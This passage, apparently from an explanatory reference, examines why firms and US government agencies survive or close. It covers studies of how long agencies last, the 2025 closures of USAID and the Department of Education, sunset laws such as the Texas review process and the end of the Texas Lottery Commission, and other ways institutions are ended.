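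Finally, conditions must stay stable long enough, and new firms must not keep bringing in worse rules. A rule that would be best once prices settle may lose money until then, so firms that follow it may fail too early. The car industry lacked this stability, since a wide range of engines helped firms in one period and harmed them in another. The weaker claim that markets tend to remove firms with heavy and persistent losses is much easier to defend than Friedman's.

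### Why badly run firms survive

Bloom and Van Reenen (2007), in *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries*, scored the management of 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. Better-managed firms were more productive and more likely to survive, but many very badly managed firms were still in business. Such firms were more common where competition was weak and where a family had passed control to the eldest son.

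*Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that tested whether such firms were making mistakes or had good reasons for their methods. Some large textile firms near Mumbai received free help from consultants, who introduced routines such as recording defects and tracking stock. Productivity rose by 17% in the first year. The firms could have adopted many of these routines earlier, but competition had not forced them to.

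Winter's growth condition helps explain why. The owners rarely trusted anyone outside the family with important decisions, so a firm could open another plant only if a relative was available to run it. The number of men in the family predicted a firm's size better than the quality of its management did. Tariffs also protected the firms from foreign competition. Well-run firms therefore had little opportunity to displace badly run ones.

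### Practices that outlast the firms that use them

A market can entrench a practice even if few of the firms that first used it survive. Levitt and March (1988) started from the observation that behaviour in organisations is based on routines. New firms can copy these routines from old ones, which makes the routines replicators and the firms their hosts.

Suppose a tenth of firms use a practice that reduces their chance of closing from 8% a year to 5%. A new firm replaces each one that closes and copies a surviving firm at random. After 68 years about half of all firms use the practice, but fewer than 1% of the original firms are still in business. The practice could spread this way even if no founder knew what it did. If new firms ignored the survivors and picked practices at random, it would never become nearly as common.

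A practice that spreads among companies may do nothing for customers. An example is the poison pill, a takeover defence that lets existing shareholders buy new shares cheaply if an outsider acquires a large stake. In *Agents Without Principles?*, Davis (1991) found that large American companies were more likely to adopt one if their directors also sat on the boards of companies that had one. Managers adopted it deliberately, but if it prevents takeovers, selection also makes it more common, because companies without it are taken over more often. Researchers disagree about how many takeovers it has prevented, so the size of this selection effect is uncertain.

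### Executives who seek power deliberately

Many scholars put more weight on what managers want. *Central perspective and debates in organization theory* (Astley and Van de Ven, 1983) contrasts natural selection with "strategic choice", the view that managers shape their organisations and the world around them. The mortality data give this view some support, because executives negotiated the mergers and acquisitions behind 45% of the deaths. Much of what looks like selection in the records was therefore deliberate.

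Some executives have also written down their aims. In 2008 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, wrote in an email that "it is better to buy than compete". Facebook bought Instagram four years later, and the US Federal Trade Commission cited the email when it sued to undo the purchase. The company, by then called Meta, won in November 2025 because the judge was not persuaded that it still had a monopoly. That ruling does not weaken the email as evidence of Zuckerberg's intent in 2008.

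*Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) examines charitable foundations linked to large American corporations. When a member of Congress joined a committee that mattered to a corporation, the corporation's foundation gave more to charities in that member's district. When a member left Congress, donations to the district fell for a time. The companies' openly political donations followed the same pattern. The companies seem to have used new opportunities for influence as they arose, which the survival of generous companies would not explain.

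But such plans often fail. Insiders said that the car makers Daimler and Chrysler merged in 1998 mainly because they thought they needed greater scale. Nine years later, Daimler sold most of Chrysler to an investment firm. The fact that today's dominant companies have ambitious leaders is therefore weak evidence that ambition made them dominant.

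## Whether United States government agencies are immortal

A company fails when too few customers pay it, but a legislature funds most government agencies, so they usually last until someone with the authority closes them. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, describe a long tradition of thinking that such closures are rare. Anthony Downs wrote in 1967 that "the older a bureau is, the less likely it is to die", and the political scientist Theodore Lowi thought that an established agency's resources help it survive. If they were right, old agencies would accumulate and collectively gain influence, even if no official wanted more power.

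### Kaufman's two lists

The political scientist Herbert Kaufman examined this belief in his 1976 book *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* He listed the organisations inside the federal executive departments in 1923 and in 1973, and checked which of those on the first list had disappeared. Of the 175 organisations on the 1923 list, 27 had ended, which is about 15%, or roughly one in 300 a year. The 1973 list had 394 organisations, more than twice as many.

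Kaufman also found that businesses failed more often than agencies died, but the comparison is rough. Business failure statistics at the time mostly covered firms that closed owing money, and left out many that merged or closed without unpaid debts. They also included small shops, which have little in common with a federal bureau.

He gave several reasons why agencies last. Many agencies are established by statute, so only Congress can abolish them. The congressional committees that oversee an agency often become protective of it, and its employees, clients and professional associations defend it too. The people who write budgets usually start from last year's figure instead of asking whether the agency should exist. Most of these reasons involve somebody who wants the agency to continue, but the budgeting habit could keep an agency going even if nobody cared about it.

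Kaufman's method of comparing lists of agencies from 1923 and 1973 could not show how long agencies usually last, because an agency that opened and closed between those dates is on neither list. Suppose a government has 100 agencies in 1923, and 85 of them still exist in 1973. It also founds another 200 after 1923, of which 120 close before 1973. Comparing the lists would reveal only 15 of the 135 closures.

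Many agencies did this. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) traced 63 federal organisations created in Franklin Roosevelt's first term, between 1933 and 1936. About 34 lasted no more than 12 years. Kaufman would have left some of these out anyway, because two-thirds of the 63 were outside the cabinet departments.

The organisations on the 1923 list had also already survived their early years, and many performed basic functions that any government needs. The 15% figure may be right for them but far too low for a new agency. Kaufman admitted that his selection was biased "heavily in favor of continuity", but readers did not always pass on the warning. Reason's review, *Are Government Organization Immortal?; Bureaucracy*, said he had answered yes to his own question.

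### Lewis on agencies created after 1945

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, avoided this problem by tracking agencies from their creation. He used the *United States Government Manual*, an official directory with an appendix of abolished agencies, to list agencies created between 1946 and 1997. He left out advisory, multinational and research bodies, and followed each of the others until it ended or until 1997, whichever came first.

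Most of the agencies ended, though the article is inconsistent about how many. Its text reports 251 terminations among 426 agencies, "or 62%", but 251 is 59% of 426. Its tables show 251 terminations among 423 agencies, which is also 59%. The 62% figure seems to come from a separate statement that 38% of the agencies still existed when the data ended. The 59% calculated from the counts is more reliable, and The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* printed that figure when it reported the study. Carpenter and Lewis later corrected the data and removed temporary agencies, which left 227 terminations among 398 agencies, or 57%.

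Lewis argued that opponents who fail to prevent an agency's creation wait for a chance to destroy it. His results fit this well. An agency's hazard rate was about 67% higher under a president from a different party than the one in office when it was created, and about twice as high when that president's party also controlled Congress. Agencies created when one party held the presidency and Congress were about 20% less likely to survive for ten years if the other party then held both.

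One of his examples is the Bureau of Mines, which had outlasted great changes in the mining industry and the creation of a rival safety agency in 1973. After winning Congress in the 1994 elections, Republicans denied the bureau its funding in 1995 and dismantled it within three months. More than 1,200 employees lost their jobs. By contrast, the Federal Helium Reserve, set up in the 1920s to supply airships, still existed in 1995. An agency can survive after losing its purpose, but powerful enemies may bring about its end.

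But an agency's own party can also abolish it. Democratic presidents and Congresses abolished 83% of the New Deal bodies that no longer existed by 2007. Democrats held the presidency and Congress for more than a decade after 1933, and many of the bodies dealt with an emergency that passed, which helps explain the high share. Lewis found that an agency's risk of termination more than doubled in wartime, when presidents reorganize the government to suit the war effort.

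Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end in a given year as those created by executive action. Selection can therefore make statutory agencies a larger share of old agencies than of new ones, without anyone intending it. Suppose half of the agencies founded in one year are created by statute and have a 2.5% chance of ending each year, while the other half are created by executive action and have a 5% chance. After 30 years, 47% of the first group and 21% of the second remain, so 69% of the surviving agencies were created by statute.

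However, somebody usually intended the statute. *Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, also by Lewis, describes how Congress deliberately shields agencies from presidents. Congress gives agency heads fixed terms, writes qualifications for the job into law, and lets some agencies bypass the White House's normal budget review. Politicians' aims can therefore explain why a particular agency is protected, while selection helps explain why so many old agencies are.

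### What counts as the end of an agency

Lewis counted an agency as ended if the government eliminated it with all its functions, or if it changed its name, location and functions, even if its staff and some of its work carried on elsewhere. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created a Surface Transportation Board to do the commission's remaining work. The Council on Economic Policy, created in 1973, became part of an Economic Policy Board a year later. Lewis acknowledged that the federal government rarely gives up an activity once Congress has authorised it.

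Researchers disagree about which changes count as the death of an agency. Van Witteloostuijn, Boin and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining the survival of public organizations*, discuss the National Archives, which moved into another agency in 1949 with a new name and extra duties. Lewis treated the result as a new agency, but Van Witteloostuijn and colleagues did not, because it kept the same head, building and staff. They thought counting such changes as deaths would make agencies look less durable than they are.

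Their data cover 142 independent federal agencies (those outside the cabinet departments). An earlier article on the same agencies, *Does organizational adaptation really matter?* (Boin, Kofman and colleagues, 2016), reports that 74 had ended by 2011. Only eight of these merged, were replaced or joined a larger body. Excluding those eight, 66 of the 142 agencies (46%) had ended.

The last column of the table below shows the number of endings divided by the total number of years the agencies existed. For Kaufman, it shows the constant yearly rate that would produce his result.

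| Study | Bodies followed | Ended | Share ended | Rate a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | 175 existing in 1923, to 1973 | 27 | 15% | 0.3% |
| Lewis | 423 created from 1946, to 1997 | 251 | 59% | 3.9% |
| Carpenter and Lewis | 398 from the same data | 227 | 57% | 3.6% |
| Boin and colleagues | 63 New Deal bodies, to 2007 | 47 | 75% | 2.5% |
| Boin and colleagues | 142 independent agencies, 1933–2011 | 74 | 52% | 1.5% |

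The yearly rates are easier to compare than the shares because the studies followed agencies for different lengths of time. Lewis's rate is more than ten times Kaufman's. Part of the gap between Lewis's rate and the rate in the study of independent agencies comes from their different definitions, but the two populations also differ, so it is impossible to say how much.

Even Lewis's rate is lower than the 6.7% a year implied by a ten-year half-life for listed companies, and both studies count as deaths many bodies that others absorbed. On that comparison, agencies last longer than companies but are far from immortal. Glor (2013), in *Do innovative organisations survive longer than non-innovative organisations?*, reviewed 33 studies of organisational deaths and reached the opposite ranking, with the highest average rate in the US federal government and the second highest in private firms.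 Her ranking is doubtful because her method distorts the rates in some studies more than in others. For example, 32.7% of one population of trade associations had disappeared over 83 years, and she divided to get 0.39% a year. This treats every association as if it had been at risk for all 83 years, including those founded near the end.

The government's influence may depend more on its programmes than on the agencies that run them. If a programme moves from an agency that is closing to a new one and still affects the same people, most of its influence has survived. Such a programme is not a replicator, because nobody has copied it. None of these studies measured how long programmes last, so the agency death rates they report cannot show that the government's influence declines when agencies close.

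### Why the risk rises and then falls

Downs expected new agencies to be the most likely to be abolished. Other theorists expected the reverse, because the coalition that created an agency is still in power at first and breaks up later. Carpenter and Lewis proposed that the risk of abolition starts low, rises and then falls, because politicians have to learn what sort of agency they have created.

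In their model, an agency can hurt politicians by bungling its task or by acting against their wishes. Both kinds of event are rare, or at least rarely reach the news. Politicians know how much damage the average agency does, but discover only through experience whether a particular one is worse. They keep a running score:

S(t) = Z(t) − λt

Here t is the agency's age, Z(t) is all the damage it has done so far, and λ is the damage an average agency does in a year. Politicians close the agency the first time its score rises above a threshold. The threshold is higher than the cost of closing the agency, because closure is practically irreversible and they learn more by waiting.

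Suppose an average agency does one unit of damage a year and the threshold for closure is 6. An agency with a clean record then causes a scandal worth 10 units. If the scandal happens when the agency is three years old, its score is 10 − 3 = 7, and it closes. If it happens at age eight, the score is 10 − 8 = 2, and the agency survives.

The hazard rate in this model begins at zero, because politicians have not yet seen how agencies perform. It rises as politicians learn which agencies are bad, and later falls back towards zero. By then most of the worst agencies have gone and the others have built up good records, and some of those last forever.

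The data broadly support this. The hazard rate peaked when agencies were about five years old, and Carpenter and Lewis's fitted curves put the peak between 5 and 12 years. The rate did not start at zero, and it rose again at 28 years, though that may be chance because few agencies were that old. The pattern is similar for the independent agencies, whose risk in the figures of van Witteloostuijn and colleagues was more than three times as high between the ages of three and nine as it was before or afterwards.

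This is good evidence against Downs's claim about new agencies, but weaker evidence for learning. Carpenter and Lewis allowed for hostile presidents and Congresses, so changes of party probably don't explain the whole pattern. But they did not check whether closures followed scandals, the model's most direct prediction. One case that fits is the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which Congress abolished in 1989 after the savings and loan crisis.

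Downs was more accurate about older agencies, whose risk of closure did fall after the peak. He thought they became safer by making allies, but the average risk would also fall if no agency became safer and the weakest closed first, as with the companies in the previous section. Closure rates by age cannot distinguish between these explanations, so researchers would have to measure the same agencies' allies over many years.

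Closing an agency costs money at first, in severance pay, relocation and deals to win over opponents, although politicians often say they are doing it to save money. Carpenter and Lewis's model therefore predicted fewer closures when the deficit was high, and that is what they found.

### Crowding and changes of mission

Organizational ecologists had found that companies fail more often when there are too many of the same kind. Agencies compete for money and political attention rather than customers. Van Witteloostuijn and colleagues tested whether crowding affected the 142 independent agencies, of which between 47 and 75 existed at any one time. An agency's risk of termination fell as the number rose to 66, then increased as it rose further. The number has not dropped below 66 since 1973.

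That fits the theory, but the evidence comes from a single government, and the apparent effect of crowding could be due to something else that changed for agencies after 1973. The researchers controlled for wars and federal revenue, which covers some of this. For agencies whose founding president had left office, their model also makes the effect on risk 23 times as large when the number of agencies rises from 70 to 75. That is hard to believe, because no year in the period saw more than about six closures. Lewis, who studied a larger set of agencies, found that the risk was lower in years when the government was adding more of them.

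Boin and colleagues used the same 142 agencies to test whether adapting helps an agency survive. They compared each year's official statement of an agency's purposes with the previous year's and counted the additions and removals. Forty-two agencies never changed their mission, and 13 changed it at least 20 times. Neither the amount of change nor keeping the same mission had a clear effect on survival.

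The timing of a change in mission seemed to matter a great deal. Agencies that made the change in the year before Congress passed a law affecting them were more than seven times as likely to end, and those that made it in the two years before were about four times as likely. Agencies that changed within two years after such a law had about an eighth of the usual risk. Boin and colleagues concluded that an agency does best to wait for orders. They suggested that an unprompted change attracts political attention and makes people suspect that something is wrong.

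These numbers can be read in other ways. An agency may rewrite its mission because its leaders can already see that Congress is unhappy, in which case the unhappiness leads to both the rewriting and the closure. The benefit of reacting to a law is also doubtful, because an agency has to survive the law before it can react. Van Witteloostuijn and colleagues replied that there was no strong survivor effect, since each law affects one agency rather than a group. But that doesn't remove the problem, because each agency still has to survive its own law before reacting. Early changes were also rare, occurring in about 1% of the yearly observations.

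If the result holds, it is evidence against the view that agencies are skilled at defending their own existence. The leaders of the March of Dimes picked a new cause before the old one ran out, and the charity still exists. They needed donors to accept the change, but they did not need a legislature's permission. An agency's leaders may be just as ambitious but have much less freedom to act.

### Officials who want subordinates and budgets

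Whether an agency grows is a separate question from whether it survives. The best-known account of growth is *Parkinson's Law*, a humorous essay with figures, published in The Economist in 1955. In it, the British naval historian C. Northcote Parkinson argued that officials multiply whatever the amount of work, because they want subordinates rather than rivals and because they make work for each other. In his example, an overworked official could share his job with a colleague of equal rank, but prefers to appoint two assistants. They soon need assistants of their own, and eventually seven people do what one did before. In his later book of the same name, Parkinson insisted that the number of officials was unrelated to the amount of work.

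Parkinson's main example was the Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy. Between 1914 and 1928, the number of large warships in service fell by two-thirds and the number of officers and men by almost a third. By his figures, the number of Admiralty officials rose by 78%, from 2,000 to 3,569.

Parliament's records also show the Admiralty's headquarters staff growing, but by less than Parkinson reported. According to a minister's answer in Hansard's *Personnel and Admiralty Staff*, it grew 54%, from 2,072 in August 1914 to 3,195 in October 1927. Another answer, in Hansard (1928), gives 54.8% for January 1914 to January 1927. The total number of people serving under the Admiralty's command, from sailors to civilians, fell 20%, from 215,331 to 172,724. There was therefore about one headquarters official for every 104 people in 1914 and one for every 54 in 1927. Parkinson may have counted a wider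 group of officials, and his period ended a year later.

The figures also don't show why the staff grew. A navy with fewer ships may still need more administrators if the ships are more complicated or if it has learned from a war that its planning was poor. Staff numbers sometimes fall, too. A few weeks after the essay appeared, a member of Parliament asked the Chancellor, R. A. Butler, about Parkinson's law. Butler joked that the theory conflicted with Newton's law that what goes up must come down, and said that the non-industrial Civil Service had shrunk by some 50,000 since October 1951 (Hansard 1955).

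In Parkinson's account, a department's growth is neither intended nor the result of selection, so it fits neither kind of explanation that this reference compares. Each official wants assistants, but nobody wants the whole department to grow by half. No department in the story outlives or outgrows a rival because of a trait. In the Price equation, the growth would belong in the second sum, which covers changes within existing bodies.

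In *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), William Niskanen, an economist who had worked in the US Defense Department, assumed that the head of a bureau seeks the largest possible budget because pay, prestige and power tend to grow with it. In his model, the legislature knows what it would pay for the bureau's services but not what they cost. The bureau can therefore offer a fixed amount of service for a fixed budget, which the legislature must either accept or go without.

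Suppose that Q inspections are worth 100Q − Q² dollars to the legislature and cost 60 dollars each. Value exceeds cost by the most at 20 inspections, where the difference is 400 dollars. But the bureau can expand to 40 inspections, twice as many as it should do, where value and cost are both 2,400 dollars. The legislature is still just willing to pay, but it no longer gains anything.

This is an intentional explanation, and it depends on the bureau having all the bargaining power. A legislature that can audit costs, or ask another agency for an offer, will do better than the one in the example. Niskanen later put more weight on the part of the budget that officials can spend as they choose, since a larger total is of little use to them if all of it is committed. Neither version explains much about closures. In Lewis's data, mostly presidents and legislators decided an agency's fate, whatever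 its officials wanted.

Officials do respond when their organisation is threatened, though. Kaufman thought that a threatened agency would have strong reasons to act. *How Government Agencies React to Termination Threats* (Askim, Blom-Hansen and colleagues, 2020) tested this in Norway, where a reform threatened many local governments with merger, and found that the threatened governments did react. Their reaction is a sign of intention, but it doesn't prove that the officials were trying to save the organisation. People who expect a merger may also want to look after their residents or themselves before it happens.

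### The closures of 2025

In January 2025 Donald Trump returned to the presidency with his party in control of Congress, and his administration set out to close two large agencies, the US Agency for International Development (USAID) and the Department of Education. President Kennedy had created USAID in 1961, and Congress established it in statute in 1998. Congress created the Department of Education in 1979. Democrats held the presidency and Congress in both 1961 and 1979, so both agencies now faced a president and a Congress from the other party, the combination Lewis had found most dangerous. They had survived it before, including in 2017 and 2018.

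The administration dismantled USAID first. It froze foreign aid on its first day in office, put most of the agency's staff on leave within weeks, and cancelled more than four-fifths of its programmes by March. On 1 July 2025 the agency stopped providing aid, and the State Department took over the remaining programmes. Congress withdrew about $8 billion of foreign aid money that month, but by the end of the year it had not repealed the law that established the agency.

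The Department of Education lost less. In March 2025 it announced that it would cut about half its staff, and Trump ordered its secretary to prepare to close it as far as the law allowed. A federal judge blocked the cuts in May, but the Supreme Court let them go ahead in July. In November the department signed agreements for the Departments of Labor, the Interior, State, and Health and Human Services to run many of its programmes. At the end of 2025 it still had a secretary, a budget and its legal duties.

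USAID ended in 2025 if an agency is defined by its staff, buildings and work, but not if it is defined by statute. A good part of its work stopped altogether instead of moving elsewhere. Carpenter and Lewis had left such cases out of their study, partly because they thought agencies rarely died in practice while surviving in law. The Department of Education is closer to the older pattern, in which an agency shrinks while other bodies carry on its programmes.

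Both agencies were old, large and backed by statute, which should have made them safe. USAID also had allies among charities, contractors and the farmers who sold it food. Two cases can't overturn averages from hundreds, but they show how much an agency's protection depends on a president's willingness to respect it. A statute stops a president from formally abolishing an agency, but in 2025 it did not stop one from sending the staff home.

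## Sunset clauses and other ways to end institutions

Defenders of a government agency can normally save it by blocking an abolition bill at any one stage. A sunset clause ends a law, programme or agency on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so defenders instead have to get a renewal bill through every stage, and critics need to block it at only one.

Suppose a bill needs approval at five stages: a committee and a full vote in each of two chambers, then the governor's signature. Suppose also that the decision at each stage has the same chance of favoring the agency, independent of the other decisions.

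| Chance that each stage sides with the agency | Chance that a bill to abolish it succeeds | Chance that a sunset date ends it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | almost 100% |
| 50% | 3% | 97% |
| 80% | 0.03% | 67% |
| 98% | almost none | 10% |

An agency with 80% support at every legislative stage is practically safe under ordinary law but would probably not survive a sunset date. Its chances of renewal are better in real legislatures, because one party often controls several stages, and legislators who see a renewal bill failing can write another.

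### From Lowi's proposal to state laws

In his 1969 book *The End of Liberalism*, Theodore Lowi proposed a "tenure of statutes" act, under which laws would come up for renewal after ten years. He thought Congress gave agencies broad powers with few instructions, which left well-organised interests to bargain over how the agencies used those powers. Renewal would force legislators to rewrite each law more clearly, using what the agency had learned. As Lowi explained in *Lowi's Intent and the Origin of Sunset*, he did not want to shrink the government. In the 1970s the campaign group Common Cause took up the idea and called it "sunset". Lowi complained that the reformers cared mainly about efficiency and short lives for agencies.

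Colorado passed the first sunset law in 1976, and 36 states had some version by 1982, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Sunset Proposals*. States ended 271 boards and agencies in those six years. Members of Congress introduced more than 70 sunset bills in 1975 and 1976, but Congress did not adopt a general sunset law. Reviews typically happen every four to twelve years, so many states copied the idea before anyone could have seen whether it worked in the long run.

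### How Texas reviews an agency

Texas adopted its sunset law in 1977. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) lists 134 bodies due for review over 12 years, or about 22 for each regular legislative session, held every two years. A few, including river authorities and agencies that the state constitution created, go through the review but cannot expire.

A Texas agency due to expire in September 2027 had to send the state's sunset commission an evaluation of itself before September 2025. The commission's staff then examine whether the state still needs the agency, how well it handles complaints, whether it duplicates another agency's work and whether a less restrictive method would do. After the staff publish a report, the commission, made up of ten legislators and two members of the public, holds a public hearing and votes on its recommendations at a later meeting. The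 recommendations go into a bill, which goes through the legislature like any other and can extend the agency for up to 12 years. If no bill passes, the agency has up to a year to wind up its business.

Between 1977 and 2025 the commission carried out 603 reviews. Texas abolished 42 agencies and programmes and merged or transferred another 54, a total equal to 16% of the reviews. With reviews 12 years apart, that is about 1.4% a year, well below the 3.9% that Lewis's data imply for federal agencies, most of which had no expiry date. The Texas count leaves out closures outside the review process and includes reviews of bodies that could not expire, so it does not show that the law protects agencies. But it gives little reason to think that the law has made them short-lived.

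The commission puts total savings at $1.1 billion since 1985, or $17 for every dollar spent on it. That is about $27 million a year, in a state whose current two-year budget exceeds $300 billion. The savings are largely the commission's own estimates, and they help to justify its funding. In 2025 it claimed $135 million in savings over the next five years. None of this comes from closing anything, and nearly all of it depends on a forecast that the prison department will place inmates in rehabilitation programmes sooner.

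### The end of the Texas Lottery Commission

The Texas Lottery Commission went through a full sunset review cycle between 2023 and 2025. In its self-evaluation, the agency answered yes when asked whether its functions still served a purpose (Texas Lottery Commission, 2023). The staff report in the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Texas Lottery Commission* (2024) criticised the agency's governing board as passive but also found a continuing need for the agency. It noted the growth of couriers, unregulated companies that bought tickets for customers and accounted for about 9% of draw-game sales.

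The Texas Lottery Commission's chair and new director struggled to answer questions about couriers and sales to minors at the public hearing in August 2024, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Texas Lottery Commission Staff Evaluation* (2025). The Sunset Commission still voted in September to continue the agency for 12 years, with a limited review after four. It also told its staff to examine the agency's leadership.

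The legislature did not follow that recommendation. Many members were angry about the couriers and about a group that had won $95 million by buying 99% of the 25.8 million possible combinations. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that the two bills to renew the agency sat untouched for months. A bill filed late in the session instead banned couriers, closed the agency on 1 September 2025 and gave its work to the state's licensing department. Of the 12 bodies reviewed in that cycle, nine could not expire and this agency was the only one abolished, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Final Results of Sunset Reviews 2024-25* (2025).

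The lottery itself survived. Senator Bob Hall, who wrote the bill, told The Texas Tribune that he would have preferred to end it, but that it brings in about $2 billion a year for public schools and legislators were too far into the budget to replace the money (*Texas Lottery Commission to be disbanded as state game gets new restrictions*, 2025). The lottery now has its own expiry date in 2029, but the money will presumably be just as hard to replace then.

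A legislature can easily get round a deadline. The agency's renewal bills had also failed in 2003 and 2005, and both times legislators kept it going through other legislation. They can also postpone the deadline, as they did in 2025 when they moved the veterinary board's expiry from 2027 to 2033.

### Do sunset laws shrink government?

*Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) collected the results of 505 reviews in 11 states, mostly from the previous ten years. States let 104 (21%) of the boards and laws expire, but 79 of these were in Ohio, which reviews many small boards and temporary committees. Without Ohio the share was 11%, close to the last row of the table at the start of this section. Some of those endings were partial. For example, Maryland closed its board of electrologists, who remove hair with electric current, but set up an electrology committee under the nursing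 board.

Renewal can become routine because agencies prepare for reviews and the weakest agencies are abolished first. Baugus and Bose estimated that a review can also take from several hundred to several thousand hours, and legislative committees then have to deal with the result. They cited a Nevada study's estimate that reviews in Texas had returned $27 for each dollar spent up to 2009. If that figure is comparable with the later one of $17, reviews since then have returned only about $9 per dollar.

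This helps explain why some states gave up their sunset laws. South Dakota suspended its law in 1979, and by 2010 Mississippi, New Hampshire, North Carolina, South Carolina and Wyoming had repealed theirs. Florida followed in 2011. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* attributes the loss of enthusiasm to reviews that were no longer likely to lead to termination. The Knee Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026), however, describes broad reviews as increasingly popular over the last two decades.

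Studies disagree about whether sunset laws reduce spending. A simple comparison by Jonathan Waller found that states with sunset laws spent slightly less than others, but the difference could have been due to chance. His fuller analysis, *The Expenditure Effects of Sunset Laws in State Governments* (Waller, 2009), concluded that the laws did reduce spending while services increased. He attributed the savings to closer supervision by legislators rather than to agency closures. This is plausible, since reviews affect every agency that goes through them but close few. If he is right, most of the effect would belong in the second sum of the Price equation, which measures change within agencies.

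*An Iridescent Sunset* (Quandt and Jones, 2026) reports far larger effects. It estimates that sunset provisions raised a state's economic output per person by $14,000, or about 60%, and gives another estimate of 27% within ten years. Neither is believable as the effect of reviewing state boards. Nearly three-quarters of the states had adopted such laws by 1982, which left few suitable states for comparison, and the average effect shrank when the researchers excluded poorly matched states. Their most robust result is a gain of about $3,000 per person in Tennessee, where agencies' rules expire within a year unless the legislature renews them. Quandt works for the Cicero Institute, which campaigns for laws of this kind. His explanation of the pattern is more persuasive than the size of the estimates. He suggests that early reviews clear out a backlog of low-value bodies and that the gains then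 fade.

### Who gains from a deadline

When an agency faces a sunset deadline, its staff, the people it licenses and the industries it regulates all want to influence the renewal. Legislators can attract donations and support by hinting that the renewal is in doubt. Baugus and Bose initially expected this to be the main purpose of sunset laws. They looked for signs of it in 25 states, such as review committees that were more partisan than the legislature or included party leaders. Only one state had both. These signs are indirect, and the researchers did not measure donations or lobbying around the reviews, so their result does not settle the question.

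One explanation for sunset laws is that they help legislators control agencies. In Niskanen's model, the legislature can refuse a bureau's budget proposal, but a threat to cut off a whole department's funding is rarely convincing. A sunset date applies to one agency at a time, and the agency closes unless legislators renew it. A few closures keep the threat believable. Texas, for example, once let its dental board expire after the board failed to reach a compromise that legislators wanted.

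The same pressure can make government larger. An agency survives only if its renewal bill passes, so lobbyists try to attach their own proposals to the bill. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, which campaigns for smaller government, complains that special interests have used these bills to expand agencies' powers. Sunset clauses may also make bills easier to pass, according to earlier research cited by Underhill and Ayres (2022), presumably because opponents expect another chance to stop them. If most of those laws are later renewed, sunset clauses could leave more laws in force than there would be without them.

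Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, accepted that expiry dates can have political drawbacks but argued that they should be the rule in some policy areas. They make most sense where legislators are uncertain now and will know much more in a few years. This is close to Lowi's original argument.

### Two surveillance powers with expiry dates

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, passed in 2001, let the FBI obtain business records for national security investigations with an order from a secret court. Congress renewed it several times, but it lapsed on 15 March 2020. The House of Representatives had voted 278 to 136 to renew it that month, and the Senate passed its own version 80 to 16 in May. President Trump then threatened a veto, and the two chambers never agreed on a text. So the power ended even though large majorities in both chambers had voted to keep it in some form.

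After the lapse, the FBI could still use the power in investigations that had begun before the deadline, and a narrower law on business records came back into force. *After the sunset* (Fagan, 2013) argues more generally that temporary laws can affect behaviour after they expire.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, passed in 2008, lets agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a warrant for each target. This collection also includes messages that Americans exchange with them. Congress renewed Section 702 in 2012, 2018 and 2024. In 2024 an amendment to require warrants for searches of Americans' messages failed in the House in a 212 to 212 tie.

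Both powers had expiry dates, but Section 702 had more determined defenders. The National Security Agency had already ended its programme of collecting phone records under Section 215, whereas intelligence officials regarded Section 702 as one of their most valuable tools. Many critics of Section 702 also wanted to restrict it rather than end it. An expiry date helps people who want to end a law much more than people who want to change it, because a change still needs a majority. Critics still gained something from the deadline, since the 2024 renewal was for only two years.

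### Advisory committees and energy rules

An expiry date does little if the people who want an institution can renew it themselves. Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, a committee that advises the federal government ends after two years unless the agency it advises renews its charter or Congress has set a different term. Even so, roughly a thousand such committees existed for most of the past few decades. The larger cuts came when presidents ordered them. In 1993 Bill Clinton told agencies to close at least a third of the committees that no statute required, and Donald Trump gave a similar order in 2019.

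In April 2025 Trump ordered agencies that regulate energy, including the Department of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, to put expiry dates in many of their rules. They had until the end of September 2025 to do so. Existing rules would end about a year after the change took effect, and new ones within five years. An agency could extend a rule for up to five years at a time, but only after inviting public comment on the rule's costs and benefits. The order excluded permitting systems that Congress had authorised.

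The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission responded in October with a measure that covered only some rules it considered outdated, not its whole rulebook. It used a fast procedure meant for changes that nobody seriously opposes. A broader measure would face a legal difficulty, because federal agencies normally have to give reasons for repealing a rule, and a court may not accept automatic expiry as a reason. The Department of Health and Human Services had adopted a similar plan for most of its regulations in January 2021. Opponents sued, and the next administration withdrew it in 2022 before it took effect.

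In Texas, the legislature decides whether an agency survives. Under the order, by contrast, officials who dislike a rule they are supposed to enforce could end it by doing nothing. A company or charity that depends on the rule would have to persuade them to act.

### Other ways to close institutions

The simplest alternative is to set an institution's closing date in advance. Congress created the Resolution Trust Corporation in 1989 to sell the assets of failed savings banks, and it closed at the end of 1995, handing its remaining work to another agency. This suits a task that has an end. It involves no selection, though, because the institution closes on schedule however well or badly it has performed.

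A closure commission can overcome local opposition. Before 1988, members of Congress protected military bases in their districts so well that the Pentagon had closed no major base for about a decade. Congress then let independent commissions draw up lists of bases to close. Each list took effect as a whole unless Congress voted to reject it, so members could not rescue individual bases. Five rounds between 1988 and 2005 closed more than 350 installations of various sizes. During a round, a base's survival depended more on its military value and less on its representative's influence. This effect ended with the rounds, and Congress has refused the Pentagon's requests for another since 2005.

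Budget caps work continuously, because programmes have to compete for a share of a fixed total. Programmes may win because they serve the public well or because they have powerful supporters. If legislators instead cut every programme by the same percentage, the cap reduces spending without favouring any programme over another. Congress can also raise its own caps, as it repeatedly did after setting spending limits in 2011.

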